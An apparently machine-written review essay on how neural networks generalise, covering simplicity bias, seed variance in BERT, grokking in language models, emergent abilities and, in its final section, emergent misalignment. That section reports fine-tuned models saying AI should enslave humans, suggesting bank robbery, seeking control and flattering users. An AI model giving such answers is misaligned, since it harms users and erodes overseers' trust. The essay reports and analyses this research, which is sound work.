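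A preference for simplicity leads a network to the general rule when the alternative is memorising a long list of answers, but to a narrow rule when that is the simpler of two that fit, as with the digit and the vehicle. In grammar, it is less clear which rule is simpler. "Move the first auxiliary" is shorter for a learner that treats a sentence as a list of words. But if a network already tracks clauses to predict centre-embedded statements, "move the main auxiliary" may add little complexity. This could explain why training a network to copy statements affects how it forms questions, although Qin and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either rule.

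Mingard and colleagues also tried photographs and handwritten digits, and networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity again generalised worse. They could not test their formula on these images because the calculations were too large, and they measured complexity differently, by how often small changes to an image alter the answer. The training algorithm may contribute other biases, and they expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

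### The same training with different results

Chance can determine which rule a network learns, even when the network starts from a well-trained language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

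The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

The team then used a diagnostic set for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works when the shortcut is applied to "The doctor and the lawyer slept", which does imply "The doctor slept", but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on examples where this shortcut fails, for which guessing would score 50%.

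| Type of example | Lowest of 100 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, such as "by the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Most models relied heavily on the shortcut, but to very different degrees, and their ordinary test scores did not show this. Even the best model got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so training many models and keeping the best would have reduced the problem but not solved it.

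These differences may persist with more training. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, and any path from one basin to another passes through settings with higher loss.

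All 100 models failed on the passive examples, however, so the cause must be something the runs had in common, such as the data, the pretrained weights or the architecture. D'Amour and colleagues make a related distinction between *structural* failures and *underspecification*. In a structural failure, the training data reward the wrong rule. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which could draw on information missing from the image, so a network that ignored the marks would have scored worse on held-out images.

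With underspecification, a model that uses the right rule would score as well as the others, but the training procedure doesn't reliably select it. Developers may therefore be able to get the right rule without giving up ordinary accuracy, but they first have to detect the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test for this: comparing accuracy between subgroups, testing on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and changing one aspect of an input to see whether the answer changes as it should. The swapped sentences are close to the last kind.

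### Adding cases that separate the rules

The most direct remedy is to include examples on which the narrow rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues added such examples to the training set in their grammar experiments. The share of questions distinguishing the two rules that GRUs without attention began with the correct auxiliary rose from 1% to 100%. On the tense task, their accuracy rose from 4% to 91%. When the added examples followed the linear rule instead, the networks learned that rule equally well, even when they had the correct grammatical trees built in. A strong bias can therefore determine which rule a network learns when the data fit several, but direct evidence can override it.

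Evidence from a related task helped much less. McCoy and colleagues trained the same kind of GRU on both tasks at once and included separating examples for only one of them. Separating examples for tense raised accuracy on separating questions from 1% to 9%, and separating questions raised accuracy on tense from 4% to 17%. Tense accuracy rose to 99% when the team gave both tasks the same type of verb phrase. But they suspect that the network didn't transfer the hierarchical rule, because the question dataset happened to contain sentences that showed the correct agreement directly.

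Other remedies don't need examples that separate the rules, but they have worked less well. Shah and colleagues tried *ensembles*, which combine the answers of several separately trained networks, and *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Neither made the networks use the complex features, and combining networks does little good if they all ignore the same information.

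*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes treating simple solutions to hard problems as suspicious. If a very small network does well on a task that researchers have struggled with for decades, it has probably found a shortcut. Its results can then be used to train a larger network, with less weight on the examples that the shortcut solves. This can work only if the shortcut fails on some of the training examples. In the original question task, the linear rule answers every training question correctly, so there would be no such examples to emphasise.

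Separating examples are therefore the best-supported remedy, but choosing them requires knowing which narrow rule the network might learn. This is easy with two known rules for forming questions and much harder when the network might rely on a feature nobody has thought of.

### Do scale and pretraining help?

Pretraining on a large amount of text might supply the missing evidence, since ordinary text contains many sentences that require attention to structure. A 2022 paper by Aaron Mueller and colleagues concludes that pretraining gives sequence-to-sequence models a bias toward hierarchical rules. But pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the right rule after fine-tuning. The 100 BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights and still learned to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the models would have differed even more if each had been pretrained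 separately.

A larger model isn't necessarily more consistent between training runs either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, these estimates fell to 0.21 and 2.08. The experiment measured only ordinary test accuracy, and fine-tuning BERT sometimes fails outright, so the variation needn't mean that the larger models learned different rules.

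Both sizes of BERT are small by current standards, and the grammar networks are even smaller, with a vocabulary of about 75 words. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or for models that learn many tasks at once.

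## Does delayed generalisation happen in large models and natural data?

Grokking is easy to recognise in modular addition because the network learns one task, goes through the same examples thousands of times and fits them at a clear point in training. The delays that Liu and colleagues produced on natural data, such as handwritten digits, depended on small training sets and unusually large starting weights. Developers train large language models very differently, so it is harder to say what would count as grokking in one.

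Large language models learn mostly through *pretraining*, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. As Li, Fan and Zhou point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), a model usually goes through this collection only about once. Nearly every passage is new when the model reaches it, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text. The model also learns many skills at once, and its loss on code, mathematics or fiction levels off at different times, so there is no single step at which it has fitted its data.

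Researchers tend to measure generalisation in large language models with benchmarks, such as sets of maths problems or programming tasks. Training and test accuracy in a modular addition run measure the same skill on different examples, but loss on text and benchmark scores measure different skills. A delay between a low loss and a high benchmark score could simply mean that solving problems is harder than predicting text about them.

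### Local grokking during pretraining

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using ten versions saved at equal intervals during pretraining. In four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry), they tracked the loss on 10,000 passages from the training data. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss dropped below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They also fine-tuned each version briefly to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks.

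Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many passages, and maths and code required far more than the other two domains. To look for delays within a domain, the team sorted the passages by when the model memorised them, and the benchmark questions by when it began to answer them correctly and kept doing so. They then matched groups of passages to groups of questions with similar content. In the four maths pairs they present, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this *local grokking*, because it happens at different times for different groups of data.

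The sorting produces part of this pattern. If we pick the questions that a model answers correctly from a certain step onwards, their average accuracy has to jump near that step. The delay is better evidence than the jump, but it depends on which questions the team matched to which passages.

The standard for calling a passage "memorised" is also loose. For the chemistry passages, the team tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, and a loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. A model can reach that loss on a passage before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects a combination of things the model has already learned, and that earlier studies might have called it generalisation.

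### Pathways through the experts

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model after the loss had levelled off. In OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts that process a passage, layer by layer, form its pathway.

The first of their two measures, *pathway distance*, compares two passages. For each layer, the team listed the most heavily used experts until they accounted for 70% of the routing weight, then joined each passage's lists into one sequence. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For example, if one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and the other uses 3 and 5, deleting expert 1 makes the two lists match.

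Early in pretraining, most passages took nearly the same pathway. The pathways then diverged, and after the model had memorised a group of passages, the pathways within that group became more similar again. The early layers changed most, while in the final layer the pathways moved further apart. Distances between the pathways of maths and code passages did not steadily decline, so the model wasn't just routing all text the same way.

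The second measure, *pathway consistency*, follows a single passage from layer to layer. The router has a vector for each expert. For each layer, the team averaged these vectors, weighted by how much the passage used each expert, and then measured how closely the averages in neighbouring layers pointed in the same direction. The averages became more closely aligned as pretraining went on.

Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency, depending on the domain. Training loss had no reliable relation to accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore propose using the measures to monitor generalisation with little computation and without running benchmarks.

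But the correlations come from fewer than ten saved versions of one model, because the team used only those from after accuracy began its lasting rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. The printed formula for consistency also gives lower values to smoother routes, which contradicts the positive correlations, so there is probably a sign error somewhere. The mathematical argument linking simpler pathways to better generalisation assumes the routing is fixed, so it can't explain why the routes change.

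### Two-step reasoning

Researchers can control artificial facts more closely than web text, and learning such facts is closer to what language models do than modular addition is. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model that has stored the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. Language models had often failed at this even when they had stored both facts.

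The team invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to others, which makes 40,000 basic facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and some of the two-step facts that follow from them, then tested it on two-step facts they had left out.

When the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for every basic one, the network fitted that data within about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen two-step facts had not passed 9.2%, and it came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking in the original sense, though on a task that involves knowledge about entities.

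The ratio of inferred to basic facts strongly affected the delay. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio at 9 hardly changed the delay as measured in passes through the data, though each pass takes more steps when the dataset is larger. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

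Their own explanation is a version of the efficiency theory, though. A network that memorises has to store every basic fact and every inferred one, whereas one that combines facts has to store each basic fact at most twice, for reasons explained below. The table applies this count to the 95% of basic facts that the team used to build inferred ones.

| Basic facts | Ratio | Facts to store when memorising | Facts to store when combining (at most) | Memorising compared with combining |
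|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 times |
| 76,000 | 7.2 | 623,200 | 152,000 | 4.1 times |
| 38,000 | 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 times |

Doubling the number of entities doubles the resources needed both for memorising and for the rule, so memorising doesn't become less efficient relative to the rule. In modular addition, the rule needs the same resources however many examples there are, which is why a critical *number* of examples makes sense there.

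The ratio of inferred to basic facts also measures the share of possible inferred facts that appear in training. Each entity has about 19 usable relations, so at most about 19 inferred facts follow from each basic one. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of them, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. Power and colleagues had already found that generalisation depends on the share of the table used in training, so these results are closer to earlier work than they first appear.

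### Why comparison carried over to new facts and composition did not

Wang and colleagues kept the remaining 5% of basic facts out of all two-step training examples, so the network learned each of these facts only on its own. It never managed to combine them, even after 2 million training steps. On a second task, comparing two entities (such as which of two people is older), a similar transformer did succeed with facts it had never used in a comparison during training.

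To find out why, the team replaced values inside the network with values from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also translated intermediate values into the tokens those values favoured. In the composition network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, which is Michelle in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact, which is about her.

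The network does the two look-ups one after the other, in different layers with separate weights, so it needs a second copy of any fact it uses in the second step. Making that copy reduces the training loss only for facts that appear as the second step of some training example. The held-out facts never do, so the upper layers don't contain them.

To compare two ages, the network looks up both in parallel in its lower layers, then compares them in its upper layers. Because neither lookup has to come first, the network needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores held-out facts in the same place as the others.

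The composition network therefore learned a narrow rule, although it got nearly everything right on the ordinary test. More training didn't help, because storing the missing copies would not have reduced the training loss. Wang and colleagues improved performance on the held-out facts by making the lower and upper layers share weights, which lets the second look-up use the facts stored for the first.

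### Is the long wait worth it?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers with shared weights on the same kind of data. A network given little direct practice on the held-out facts fitted its training data in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the right linking entity for held-out facts, but it answered questions about those facts reliably only after about a million steps.

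The team then added training questions that combined each held-out fact with a familiar one, using the held-out fact as the first step in one question and the second step in another. Questions that combined two held-out facts were still left out of training. The network learned to answer these within 300,000 training steps, using the same linking entity as the network that had taken a million. He and colleagues conclude that the network learns this method early for the facts it has practised combining, and that the delay is the time it takes to extend the method to other facts. A developer who has enough examples of combined facts can avoid this delay.

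When the added questions used held-out facts only as the second step, accuracy still rose late, so the curve looked like grokking. But the linking entity no longer appeared correctly in the middle layers. This network also later failed to combine new facts with old ones, while the others partly succeeded. A delayed jump in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned the intended method.

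He and colleagues fine-tuned the better networks on 2,000 new basic facts and then asked them two-step questions. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. When the new fact came second, they found the linking entity but got the answer wrong until they had another long period of training or many more examples. These results all come from transformers with shared weights, which differ from most language models.

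### A network that kept memorising

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a long run in which a larger network never generalised. They trained character-level transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out four of the 200 possible problems (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). They tested the models on each omitted problem ten times, giving a score out of 40.

A network with about 1,460 parameters got all 40 right, and three larger ones got none. Barron and White then trained the largest, with 10.6 million parameters, for 1.5 million iterations, and its score stayed at zero. They suggest that a large network may settle permanently on memorising.

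The long run is weak evidence for this. It was a single run, and it tested only four different problems. Its learning rate was at most 0.000001, with a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay alone would have reduced each weight by at most about 14% over all 1.5 million iterations. In the modular addition runs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the same reduction takes 150 steps. The run was therefore a much shorter test than its number of iterations suggests. With only 196 examples to store, memorising may also have been the more efficient solution.

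Barron and White reported the smallest network's best score from any point in the run, and that score included the held-out problems. When they gave the network numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions and under 5% of the new subtractions right. Still, the difference between network sizes fits Song and Ye's finding that larger networks memorise before they can learn the rule.

In a 2025 position paper, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that there is little evidence of grokking in practical applications, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a puzzle that needs its own explanation. But they defend using grokking to test general theories of deep learning.

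Both points seem reasonable. The clearest examples of delayed generalisation still come from artificial tasks, and few developers would keep training for 50 times as long as a model took to fit its training data. But grokking experiments have ruled out some simple theories, such as the idea that late generalisation always requires the weights to shrink.

### Sudden jumps with scale

Large language models show a different kind of sudden improvement, which researchers call *emergent abilities*. Models up to a certain size score close to chance on some task, and larger ones do well. This improvement appears between models of different sizes, while in grokking it occurs within one training run.

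Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
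|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a metric gives credit only when every token in a long answer is correct, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on each token will still score low. Its score then rises sharply as the model makes smaller gains in per-token accuracy. A metric that gives partial credit would show steady progress throughout.

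This can't be the whole explanation for grokking in modular addition, where the answer is a single token and the test loss also falls suddenly. But even there, Nanda and colleagues used smoother measures to detect earlier progress that accuracy didn't show.

Chance can produce another kind of misleading curve. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that an average over random seeds can hide two groups, networks that learned the task and networks that didn't. Suppose that at one model size, two networks in ten score 95% and the other eight score 5%. The average is 23%, although no network scored near that. If six in ten succeed at the next size, the average rises to 59%, but someone who trained one network at each size might see a jump from 5% to 95%, or no change.

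On this account, networks that succeed really do differ from those that fail, but the probability of success can change gradually with size. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since some jumps may come from the choice of metric and others from differences between random seeds. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, researchers are still debating how much of emergence is an artefact of measurement.

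### Why larger models learn rare tasks

Whatever the shape of the curve, larger models do learn some tasks that smaller ones miss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, the study behind The Decoder's article, argue that this can happen even when the smaller model is able to represent the task and has unlimited data. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

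L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks the last term towards zero but does not change A/N^α. Huang and colleagues note that the formula may not hold in such extreme conditions, so they use it only as motivation.

They then analysed a simple network that learns many regression tasks at once through a shared layer of N neurons. Each task has several features, which differ in importance. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that in both tasks the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

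| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.038 |

A network with four neurons uses all of them on the common task, and it needs a fifth before it learns anything lasting about the rare one. More data with the same mix of tasks doesn't change this order.

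The small network goes through what Huang and colleagues call an *update-and-forget* loop. An example of the rare task moves the weights a little towards that task, and the common examples that follow move them back. When two tasks share a single neuron, a fraction of about e^(−2ηG) of the change remains after G steps on the common task, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 steps and 14% after 100. If the next rare example comes much later than that, the network has to start learning the rare task again.

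A wider network has enough neurons to learn the common tasks well. Its errors on them become small, so common examples then barely change the weights, and the effect of a rare example lasts until the next one. An experiment tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplying the missing examples all at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost what they had learned from one batch before the next arrived, while wide ones built on it.

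To test the idea on language models, the team next trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens with secret values from 0 to 99. In one, the model had to tell whether the first of two tokens had the smaller value, and in the other it had to add the values modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. The frequency of inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

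The larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than the smaller ones needed, and did well on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when the examples were frequent enough. As in small networks, waves of particular frequencies appeared inside the models that learned to add.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can grok a task while it learns from ordinary text, but the task was artificial and the model saw its examples more than once. Over 50,000 steps, each of the 5,000 training pairs comes up about 10,000 times at 1,000 examples per batch, compared with about once at one example every ten batches.

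Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text interfered with the comparison task. They compared the direction in which the text pushed a set of neurons with the direction that would have improved the task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity was about 0.0001 in the model with 1 billion parameters, so the two directions were almost unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the similarity varied widely between batches, so the text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task.

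Size therefore seems to have opposite effects in different settings. Barron and White's larger networks had one small task and ample capacity to memorise it, and they did not learn the rule. In Huang and colleagues' models, the task competed with everything else in the text, and a model had to retain individual examples long enough to learn what they had in common. Barron and White saw similar competition when they added 50 facts about capital cities to the arithmetic problems. Their smallest network's accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 31%, and it no longer solved any of the held-out problems.

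A developer who wants a small model to learn a rare skill could include more examples of it instead of training a larger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient, but they didn't compare the costs. They also didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or train models for much longer than usual. In the language models, they varied only how often a task appeared, not how complex it was.

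## Why can training on a narrow task change a model broadly?

In modular addition and English grammar, researchers want a network to learn the broader rule that fits its training data, but when developers fine-tune a language model, the broader rule can be the harmful one. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and colleagues found it by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

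### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when asked questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* mentions another, which advised a bored user to try taking expired medications.

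The 20% figure depends on how the team measured it. A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The standard test has only eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most later studies kept this method, and that the rate changes with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but comparing a model with its control in the same study is still fair.

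Betley and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code in general isn't the cause. In the second, more informative control, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, at least on the ordinary test.

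The code has security holes in both cases, so training on such code can't be enough to cause the broad change. The cases differ in the kind of assistant that would write it. An assistant that hides a vulnerability in a program for an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious, while one that supplies the same code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text how people's behaviour in one situation relates to their behaviour in others, so training it to hide vulnerabilities from users can also make other malicious answers more likely.

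Training that includes a legitimate reason can still produce misalignment, though. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" before the usual questions. Models trained on the educational version then gave some misaligned answers, while the original model gave none. The legitimate reason had at least partly confined the bad behaviour to conversations that mention teaching.

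### Bad advice and a sudden change

Models trained on insecure code often give incoherent answers to ordinary questions, which makes it harder to tell bad intentions from damaged abilities. Edward Turner and colleagues reduced this problem in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent answers from earlier models trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

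The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training models on incorrect answers in eight domains, including car maintenance, law and mathematics. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones, so harmful training data may be hard to catch by skimming.

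Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Rewarding incorrect answers again led to broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the broad behaviour draws on something already present in the model.

The misalignment can develop abruptly. Turner and colleagues looked for the change in models fine-tuned with a very small *LoRA adapter*, which trains a small addition to the original weights without changing the weights themselves. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so researchers can easily follow its direction during training. According to a summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the direction for misalignment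 within a narrow window of training steps.

Broad change from narrow training resembles grokking in that several solutions fit the training data, and something other than the data has to determine which one the model learns. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or about everything, and both would fit its training examples. But this is not grokking, even if the behaviour changes suddenly, because no memorising phase has to come first. In most of the fine-tuning runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

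### A bad character or a similar question?

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for a feature that could link bad car advice to robbing banks. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each feature to the original model's activity, a technique called *steering*, and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most.

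The feature with the strongest effect seems to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved their answers. It was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Some of the reasoning models trained with bad rewards also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The results of adding and subtracting the feature are the better evidence, since they show that changing it changes the behaviour.

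Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to describing this as a switch to an evil persona. They measured how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training questions inside the model before any harmful training. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. When they told a model in its prompt to behave badly, the harmfulness of its answers did not depend on distance in this way.

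The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also report the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. But similar results appeared in many other layers, and a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, without changing its content, made it much less effective at causing misalignment. Rewriting insecure code as advice had the opposite effect. Across all models and datasets tested, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

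These findings are strong evidence against a model turning evil all at once and in every conversation. A persona could still become active to different degrees with different questions, and the steering experiments give good reason to think that this contributes. The bad behaviour also differs between models in ways that a single "evil" scale would miss. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code leads more to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads more to harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues tested separately for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and toxic language, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ considerably in how often they showed each kind.

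### Why not learn only the narrow behaviour?

A model can learn to misbehave in just one domain, but training usually makes it misbehave more broadly. Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), trained narrowly misaligned models by penalising changes to their answers on other subjects. By their measures of efficiency and stability, the broad solution was easier to reach. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the solution that fits the data with smaller weights, although here the favoured solution is undesirable.

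Zhang and colleagues asked whether ordinary training choices could lead to a better solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Then they looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The better run would have learned the bad advice at least as well, with less effect on its behavior elsewhere.

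They found no strong example. On a test with only 24 questions, the biggest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100, but on 320 questions about harmful subjects it was only about 2. The large difference on the short test was probably due to which questions it happened to contain. On the longer test, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better were also more broadly misaligned. Still, this was one model and one dataset, and Soligo and colleagues' penalty shows that a narrow solution exists, even though the different schedules didn't lead to it.

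Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested many more settings on five models. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, p_in, with the rate in another domain, p_out, and found that

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β determines how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the same line. Weight decay, which strongly affects grokking, reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn its training task less well.

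Training only some of the layers changed the slope, β. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, training only the first three layers gave a β of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. The table uses these slopes with an invented α of −1.

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Unsafe answers elsewhere, first layers (β = 0.63) | Unsafe answers elsewhere, last layers (β = 0.37) |
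|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 35% | 26% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

The last layers had the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. But the choice of layers made no consistent difference to sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which spread almost completely regardless. The lines are also less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit them. For such models, they typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in sycophantic ones.

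### What the model brings to fine-tuning

If the training settings matter so little, much of the outcome may depend on the original model's existing tendencies, which researchers call its *prior*. Zhang and colleagues tested this by recording the model's internal activity on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning, then using it to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. The predictions worked with activity from either the ordinary chat model or the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

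So the model already contains information about which questions will go wrong. Some probably go wrong because the model represents them much as it represents the training questions. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on training and test questions in similar directions, and that the shifts were more alike when the questions were represented more similarly before fine-tuning. This relation was strong in a middle layer, at the last word of the question, and much weaker in the final layer. They suggest that the model has too few varied examples to learn when the new behaviour should not apply. The grammar networks had the same problem when no training question distinguished the two rules.

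The results leave at least half of the variation unpredicted, and activity that predicts an outcome needn't cause it. The alignment scores of the pretrained and fine-tuned models correlated at only about 0.3, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Zhang and colleagues found that when one model is fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, the same questions don't go wrong to the same degree, so the prior doesn't determine everything. They trained only LoRA adapters, and the prediction experiments used only Qwen models.

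Forgetting may be a simpler cause of some of the damage. Fine-tuning can make a model lose parts of its earlier safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the answers with the most votes caused some. Forgetting might explain that last result, which a theory of bad personas doesn't obviously explain.

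One round of fine-tuning can also change the prior for the next. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model to have a different default persona, then fine-tuned it with a particular text before every prompt. The effects of the second round spread more to prompts without that text than they did in a model that skipped the first round. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same harmful dataset if their models had different earlier training.

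### Broad changes from harmless data

Training data don't have to be harmful to have this effect. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. In the training data, for example, the assistant said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos when asked about music. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions, while a control trained on popular tastes did not. Because these tastes are harmless, the model can't simply have extended harmful behaviour from one subject to others. Tan and colleagues think the strange preferences still made the model less like its usual helpful character.

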